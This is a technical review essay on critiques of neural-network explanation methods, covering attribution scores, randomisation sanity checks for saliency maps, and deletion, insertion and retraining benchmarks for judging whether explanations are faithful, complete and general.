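# Critiques of explanation methods for neural networks: are the explanations faithful, complete and general?

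## What explanation methods do, and what it takes for an explanation to be right

Explanation methods for neural networks are procedures for finding out why a network gave a particular output, or what it learned in training. Engineers use them to debug models, and a doctor or loan officer may see their results beside a prediction. Most of them give post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training for a network that wasn't designed to be readable. An explanation may be a coloured map over an image, a diagram of internal parts or a paragraph of text. Nobody knows the network's actual reasons beforehand, so explanations can't simply be compared with them, and a large literature deals with how to check explanations in other ways. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation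 quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

A neural network passes numbers that stand for pixels or words through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations, the numbers that the layers compute, change with each input. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "dog".

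### Scores for the parts of an input

An attribution method scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to one output. The scores, laid over the input, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map.

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes when feature xᵢ changes slightly and everything else is held fixed. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies this slope by the feature's value. In a linear model, the product is exactly the feature's term in the sum. Networks are not linear, and the slope at one point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the only feature, x, gets a score of zero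 under both methods.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at x minus the output at the baseline x′. This property is known in the literature as "completeness", but we call it sum-completeness to distinguish it from another sense of the word, discussed below.

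SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule from 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, and here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let n be the number of features. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

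where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The formula has a plain reading: add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all orders. Someone still has to decide what the output is when a feature is "absent". Lundberg and Lee take the expected output given the features that are present. A simpler version sets each absent feature to its baseline value; Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it Baseline Shapley. SHAP scores are sum-complete too, under the name "local accuracy".

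A function small enough to work by hand shows how far that property goes. Take f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) at the input (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0). For Integrated Gradients, the line from the baseline runs through the points (2α, α). The first number is the larger one all the way along, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are (2, 0). (The function has a kink where its inputs tie, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the scores for networks with such kinks coincide with those for smoothed approximations.)

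Baseline SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 2, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 1, and x₁ then adds another 1. The average contributions are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

Both pairs add up to 2, so we can't use sum-completeness to determine which is right. One can argue for (2, 0) because the smaller number never reaches the output, and for (1.5, 0.5) because x₂ would have made the output 1 if x₁ had been missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan faced the same choice for the minimum of two numbers and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

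Lundberg and Lee put a version of the puzzle to 52 people. In their story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and nothing, while Integrated Gradients would give the first man all $5. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT, the other method tested, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. This is good evidence about how people divide credit for a maximum, but weaker evidence about a network, because the participants knew the rule and the rule alone does not determine the shares.

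The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the output equally between x₁ and x₂. With baseline (1, 0), it assigns all of the output to x₂, since only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because they compare the input with different baselines.

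### Other kinds of explanation

Two more methods for image classifiers start from gradients. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, and at each ReLU it lets the signal through only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative signals, which leaves a map of the pixels that push the score up. Grad-CAM works on a late layer whose activations form grids that line up with regions of the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values to produce a coarse heatmap.

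Transformers, the design behind current language models, compute attention weights as part of their normal operation. For each position in a text, a component called an attention head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each position. People who use the weights as an explanation take a large weight as a sign that the word mattered.

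A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations in one layer of a network. The network stays unchanged. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the property can be recovered from that layer, and comparing layers shows where it is easiest to recover.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals, describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a response to the difficulty of labelling single neurons, which often react to several seemingly unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns h into a longer list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Standard training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,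 where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second keeps the nonzero coefficients few and small. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers, or a language model working for them, collect the texts on which a latent is most active and label it, for example, "words of praise".

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Researchers look for one by altering components and seeing how the output changes. In an ablation, they remove a component or overwrite its activations with zeros or averages. In activation patching, they overwrite the activations with those from a run on a different input. They can measure a component's effect as the right answer's score in the ordinary run minus its score in the patched run, and they include components with large effects in the circuit. One of the best-known circuits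 is in a two-layer language model that continues the sequence A B C A B with C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the second layer, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B.

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either as a justification after the answer or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component, and a system of that type can display the rule it has executed. A language model has no such rule to display, but Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis that it has privileged access to its own internal states and can learn to put them into words.

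### What can be wrong with an explanation

The evidence on these methods bears on four questions: whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible, whether it is complete, whether it holds beyond the cases researchers used to build it, and whether the evidence supports the kind of claim they make. The maximum function can illustrate all four because there is more than one way to compute it. Suppose network A computes x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and network B computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both return the maximum for every input. But at (2, 1), A's hidden unit has activation 0 and its output is just x₁, while B adds its hidden unit's activation of 1 to x₂, which is also 1.

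An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. They argue that people cannot detect the problem by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An odd-looking heatmap is ambiguous for the same reason. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, either the explanation or the model could be at fault.

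Explanations that help people make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, but those words would have played no part in the model's decision.

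Jacovi and Goldberg also object when critics call a method unfaithful because its explanation and the network disagree on some input. Any explanation simpler than the network loses information, so a determined search will always find such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, though it makes the work harder, because measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, which they leave to future research.

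An explanation can be faithful to the function a network computes or to how the network computes it. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley depend only on the function, so they give the same scores for networks A and B. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan require this of any attribution method, because they think credit should not depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training happens to reach. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide credit among inputs, but a method with this property cannot show which computation took place.

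An explanation can be complete in one sense but not in another. It is sum-complete if its input scores add up to the required total, and mechanism-complete if it includes every internal part that contributes to the behaviour. The scores (2, 0) are sum-complete but mention no internal parts. The explanation "network A copies x₁ to the output" accounts for the output at (2, 1) but omits the hidden unit that A needs whenever x₂ is larger than x₁. Barez and colleagues describe the same gap in language models, where a study may correctly find a block that retrieves facts about Paris but miss other pathways that help retrieve them.

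"Network A copies x₁" also fails to generalise, since it is false at (1, 2). An explanation of a real network may likewise fail on rephrased inputs, or on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in source or kind from the data the explanation was based on. It may also fail for copies of the network that start training from different random weights, and for other models altogether. Separately trained models may learn the same algorithm but encode it differently, so a finding about one model's activations may not hold for another. A narrow explanation can still be right, as long as nobody presents it as a broad one.

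The last question is how strong a claim the evidence supports. If network A had an extra hidden unit that stored x₁ + x₂ and connected to the output with a weight of zero, a probe could read the sum from that unit perfectly, although the network made no use of it. The probe would show only that activations correlate with a property. An intervention shows more, because it establishes what a unit does for a given input. Setting the original hidden unit to zero at (2, 1) leaves the output of A at 2 but lowers the output of B to 1. Explaining the mechanism requires saying what each part computes and how the parts together produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues rate evidence that an intervention changes a behaviour as much weaker than such an explanation.

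It also raises the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence supports only one explanation or several incompatible ones. Outputs alone can never distinguish A from B. The ablation can, but only because we know that A and B are the only candidates, whereas nobody knows all the candidates in a large network.

Any result needs a baseline for comparison, because a search for probes, latents or circuits will usually turn up something. A random baseline repeats the same analysis with the network, labels or components randomised, to show what score arises without any learned structure. For a circuit, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size. If this does as much damage as ablating the circuit, the effect was not specific to the circuit.

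## Randomising the network: sanity checks for saliency maps

An attribution map that reflects what a network has learned should change if someone erases the learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the first they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and in the second they trained the network on shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be explaining what the network learned, however sensible they look. (Researchers have since used randomised networks as a control for probes and sparse autoencoders too.)

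The appearance of an attribution map is a poor guide to whether it reflects what the network did. Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a network nor training data. Some of the maps were strikingly similar to the edge detector's output for the same photographs. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird beside the prediction "bird" may conclude that the network relied on the bird, but an edge detector would produce the same outline whatever the network did.

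### The two tests

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random values from a truncated normal distribution. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. After each step, they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

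They randomised Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used two smaller kinds of network, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every patch of the image. The other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer before.

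They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

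For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a second network of the same design until it got more than 95% of the training examples right. This network had memorised its examples and did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan is the same whether the network was trained on true or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

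Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed in the weight test, even when no trained weights were left, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and a network with random weights. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps more, but they still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

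The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The bird in one photograph remained visible in their maps after several steps of randomisation, and the similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high. However, the rank correlation that takes sign into account fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The same pixels still had large scores, but the signs of those scores had become random.

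### Why a map can outlast the weights

For these two methods, the reason is that both multiply a slope by the input. For example, if an image has four pixels of brightness 0, 0, 3 and 4, and the network's slope is +1 at each pixel, gradient times input gives the scores (0, 0, 3, 4). If randomisation then sets each slope to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the dark pixels still score 0 and the others score ±3 and ±4. The rank correlation with the original map is always 1 if absolute values are used, but averages 0 over the possible outcomes if the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues got the same effect by multiplying real images by random vectors. It was strongest for images like MNIST digits, where most of the background is zero.

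To check this, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, randomised an Inception network from the top down and computed Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by (x − x′). Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it.

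Even a plain gradient can trace edges if the network is convolutional, whether or not the network has been trained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine neighbouring ReLU units are active. Across a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map.

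Guided Backpropagation needs a different explanation, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already supplied. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Let y be a patch of the image, wᵢ a filter and vᵢ the weight that connects the filter's output to the class score. Up to scale, the patch contributes this to the map:

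Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · 1[wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ

The middle factor is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. An active filter points in roughly the same direction as the patch. When many random active filters are added up, everything except this shared direction cancels out, so the sum looks like the patch. The ordinary gradient has vᵢ in place of max(vᵢ, 0). Since vᵢ is negative as often as positive, the shared direction cancels too, leaving only noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative terms, so it reproduces the image whichever class is being explained.

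The recovery also depends on small filters, because a small patch has few directions to average over. In experiments with random weights, a convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

Training only partly changes this. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the trained filters screen out some patches, such as those without edges, and Guided Backpropagation reproduces the rest. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps differed far more when computed with the gradient than with Guided Backpropagation. The researchers also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

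Experiments by Nie and colleagues also count against the strongest version of the 2018 result. When they randomised only the first layer of VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map became blurry, and with fully random weights it showed every fine detail of the photograph instead of a selection. So the map does depend on the weights, mainly those of the early layers and hardly at all those of the later layers, where the network separates one class from another. Adebayo and colleagues reported almost no change whichever layer they randomised, but they used different networks, and Nie and colleagues judged these maps by eye. Even with these caveats, calling the map "independent of the model" looks too strong.

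### Objections to the tests

The first dispute was about the signs of the attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that the method passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs. This agrees with the signed correlations in the original paper. The sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, so it seems wrong to fail the method for a map of absolute values. But many published heatmaps show absolute values, and the warning still applies to people reading them.

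The choice of measure also complicates the comparison between images and text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the weight test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative sentences. Integrated Gradients changed at once, with or without the multiplication. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so scrambled signs alter the total. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that findings about images do not carry over to text. That caution is reasonable, but they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used signed rank correlation for the images, it too fell to near zero after the first step, so some of the contrast may come from the measures.

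Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The maps for the two networks would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights.

In statistical terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld would remove the confounding by measuring

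Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(T = t | X = x)

where S(x; M) is the map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of task t given the image. With natural tasks only, this is the original test. They argue that there is no reason to stop at natural tasks, and built others in which the right map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it.

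In the simplest task, a network had to classify whether half of a digit was missing. In the second, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to classify the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy. The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs joined together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network had to classify each pair by the photograph that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the last two, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

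This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights in general. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. The evidence is limited because Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and relied on example maps rather than similarity scores. Their result is also compatible with Nie and colleagues' account. If training on pairs makes the early filters remove baboons, a method that reproduces whatever gets through will show only the espresso, but it could still fail to distinguish between two classes that both get through.

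Binder and colleagues criticise the randomisation itself. Cascading randomisation starts at the top, so the lower layers stay intact for most of the test. If these layers compute φ(x) and the random layers above them compute g, then a pixel that φ does not respond to can't affect g(φ(x)), whatever the weights in g. A faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations are given random weights, and one group is at least ten times as strong as the other. A theorem in the paper implies that when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape.

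The randomisation test relies on the assumption that new weights give the network a new function. This is only partly true of networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a network of this type, and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after were still strongly correlated. If the network still computes nearly the same function, a saliency map that changed completely would be unfaithful.

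Their other target is SSIM. For each patch, the index includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a constant. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero and so, as long as C₂ is small beside the variances, is the whole factor. A procedure that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would get the best possible result. This matters in practice because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

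Binder and colleagues found signs of this when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than them in the weight test. They acknowledge that blurred images are unnatural inputs, so this ranking isn't authoritative either. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

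Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test with two variants that also appear in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The smooth variant uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. The efficient variant drops the similarity measure. It randomises the whole network at once and records how much the complexity of the map rises, assuming that a map based on learned weights becomes less orderly when those weights are gone. Full randomisation avoids the problem of intact lower layers. A method that produces noisy maps from the start should also no longer score best, because the complexity of its maps can rise only a little. Hedström et al. report that both variants are more reliable than the original test. Neither changes the task, so the objection by Yona and Greenfeld also applies to them.

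### What remains of the 2018 findings, and how people use the test now

The basic premise that a method can't explain a network it ignores has survived. Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept it, as do Binder and colleagues. The warning about appearances has also survived, and the multiplication effect and the recovery theorem have if anything strengthened it. The case against Guided Backpropagation holds in a narrower form. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, its maps reveal little about why the network chose one class over another, a conclusion that rests on the class comparisons by Nie and colleagues as much as on randomisation. The broader claim that the method is independent of the network does not hold, and neither does a plain verdict of "failed" on Integrated Gradients.

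In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing both tests and cite the 2018 paper for this, although that paper reported mixed results. They do note, however, that the outcome depends on the implementation, the network and the data. They recommend running the tests on any attribution method used on images, and describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

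Passing is not sufficient, because the test can show that a map depends on the weights but not that it depends on them in the right way. The noise procedure, for example, passes and explains nothing. A method can also pass after a small adjustment. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input so that it used the gradients of all the class scores rather than just the chosen one. The modified method passed, but the paper presents better maps only as a possible side benefit.

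In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied 11 image classifiers and five explanation methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. On photographs of pets, they randomised ten layers of eight of the networks and computed one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.998, so every method passed in the sense that its maps changed.

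A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had the highest values, at least 0.90 for all five methods. Cedro and Chlebus also took the highest-scoring pixels in each map, as many as the animal's outline contained, and measured the share that fell inside the outline. For this network the share was 36% to 46%, depending on the method. Picking pixels at random would give about 30%, because the animals covered that much of the average picture. So maps that depended almost entirely on the trained weights were only modestly better than chance at locating the animal.

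That doesn't prove the maps unfaithful, because the network may have used the background. The same doubt applies to their chest X-rays. The networks detected collapsed lungs reasonably well, yet only 1% to 3% of the top-scoring pixels lay in the area that doctors had marked, which covered 1.4% of the average image. Either the networks relied on something other than the lung injury or the maps failed to show what they relied on. Cedro and Chlebus lean towards the first explanation. They did not run the weight test on the X-rays, but a pass would have been compatible with both explanations.

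They also treat the size of the change as informative, and conclude that maps from deeper and pretrained networks depend more on learned weights. This resembles the kind of ranking Binder and colleagues warn against. Grad-CAM, which produces the smoothest maps of the five, had the lowest score in every network they tested, as one would expect if noise raises the score.

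## Deleting inputs, shifting them and swapping attention weights

If a map marks the pixels that a network relied on, deleting those pixels should change the output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) built the two most common versions of this test, deletion and insertion. They wanted a test that didn't depend on human judgement, since a map that looks wrong to people can still be faithful.

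### Deletion and insertion curves

In the deletion test, researchers overwrite pixels in small steps with a fixed value such as black, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. They plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels deleted. A good saliency map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, giving a large area.

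Suppose a photograph has four patches, a, b, c and d, and the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9. Map P ranks the patches in the order a, b, c, d, and map Q ranks them in the reverse order. The probabilities might be:

| Map and test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, deletion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Q, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
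| P, insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Q, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

Map P wins both tests. But when patch a turned black, the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, and there are two possible reasons. Patch a may have shown the fish, or the network may have reacted to a black square of a kind it never met in training. Petsiuk and colleagues were aware of the problem. They warned that an oval region restored on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier, and used a blurred background for insertion to reduce the risk. (Researchers who ablate internal components face the same difficulty.)

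### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. Most of the information had survived, so the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

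Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network after each removal. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on each modified set. A better map should lower the accuracy more. They tested 18 methods and variants on three sets of photographs.

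The common methods did worse than both random deletion and an edge detector. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed, accuracy was 66.8% for the gradient, 68.2% for Integrated Gradients and 70.4% for Guided Backpropagation, against 63.5% for random deletion and 65.9% for the edge detector. Guided Backpropagation slightly beat random deletion when 10% of the pixels were removed, but not at 90%. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, made the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random deletion. Applied to the gradient, they lowered accuracy to 11% and 10%.

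The methods did poorly partly because the ranking used signed scores, which put strong negative evidence last, although a network may depend on it as much as on positive evidence. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random deletion. The finding that these methods are no better than random therefore holds when pixels are ranked by signed score, but not for every way of using the methods.

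Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left pixel, but when that pixel is deleted, a new network can learn to use the right one, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an effect, and they delete different fractions of the pixels, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly once all the copies are gone. Even so, ROAR measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which may differ from the information the original network used.

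### Holes that give away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the holes left by deleted pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Deleting the pixels that a faithful map highlights leaves a hole on the object's side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the faithful map fails the test.

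They express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the label, M the shape of the deleted region and x′ the image after deletion, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what a researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if the hole is plainly visible, because M then adds no information to x′.

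The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the deleted regions in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With regions selected using one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deletions hard to detect. They checked it by deleting the most important pixels first, then the least important first, since the two orders ought to rank methods similarly. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the new fill. In the comparison of Integrated Gradients with three averaged variants, SmoothGrad moved from last place to first when the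 most important pixels were deleted first. Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD omits it and needs about 1% of the computing time that retraining required.

Two tests can agree and both be wrong if they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias shared by ROAR and ROAD. They first compared two ways of choosing pixels to delete, neither of which uses the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, deleting a random half of the pixels left retrained networks with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. With 90% of the pixels deleted, accuracy was 62% and 5%, respectively. Scattered missing pixels are easy to infer from their surroundings, but deleting a large rectangle can remove the whole bird.

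They then smoothed real attribution maps without using the image or the network. Gaussian smoothing improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar gain from smoothing one method's maps. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that such smoothing cannot add information about the network. This doesn't prove that smoothed maps are worse explanations, because averaging can also remove noise. The results for random rectangles are harder to dismiss. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so the shape of what these methods delete may account for some of their large lead.

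### The fill value picks the winner

Deletion scores computed without retraining the model depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 replacements that included black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly from one replacement to another.

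This happens even in a linear model. Take f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5). If deletion sets a feature to zero, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more. If deletion adds random noise instead, the same noise changes the output three times as much when added to x₁ as when added to x₂, whatever their values, so x₁ matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and RISE are optimal when deletion sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it uses uniform noise. RISE builds its maps by blacking out random parts of the image and recording the output, so it has an advantage in a test that also blacks out pixels.

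Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this is worrying because the steadiness came from images unlike the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in that data, as measured by the network's activations. Most of the deletion score accumulated close to the original photograph. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion on the same grounds, and adds that sharp maps tend to score well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

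None of the usual fills for deleted parts of an image both removed the information and kept the image natural. Software that paints in a realistic replacement doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the software replaces the deleted snow with more snow. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that brings the activations just before the last layer close to zero, and use it to fill the deleted parts. This balanced the two aims better, although the search may not find the best such image.

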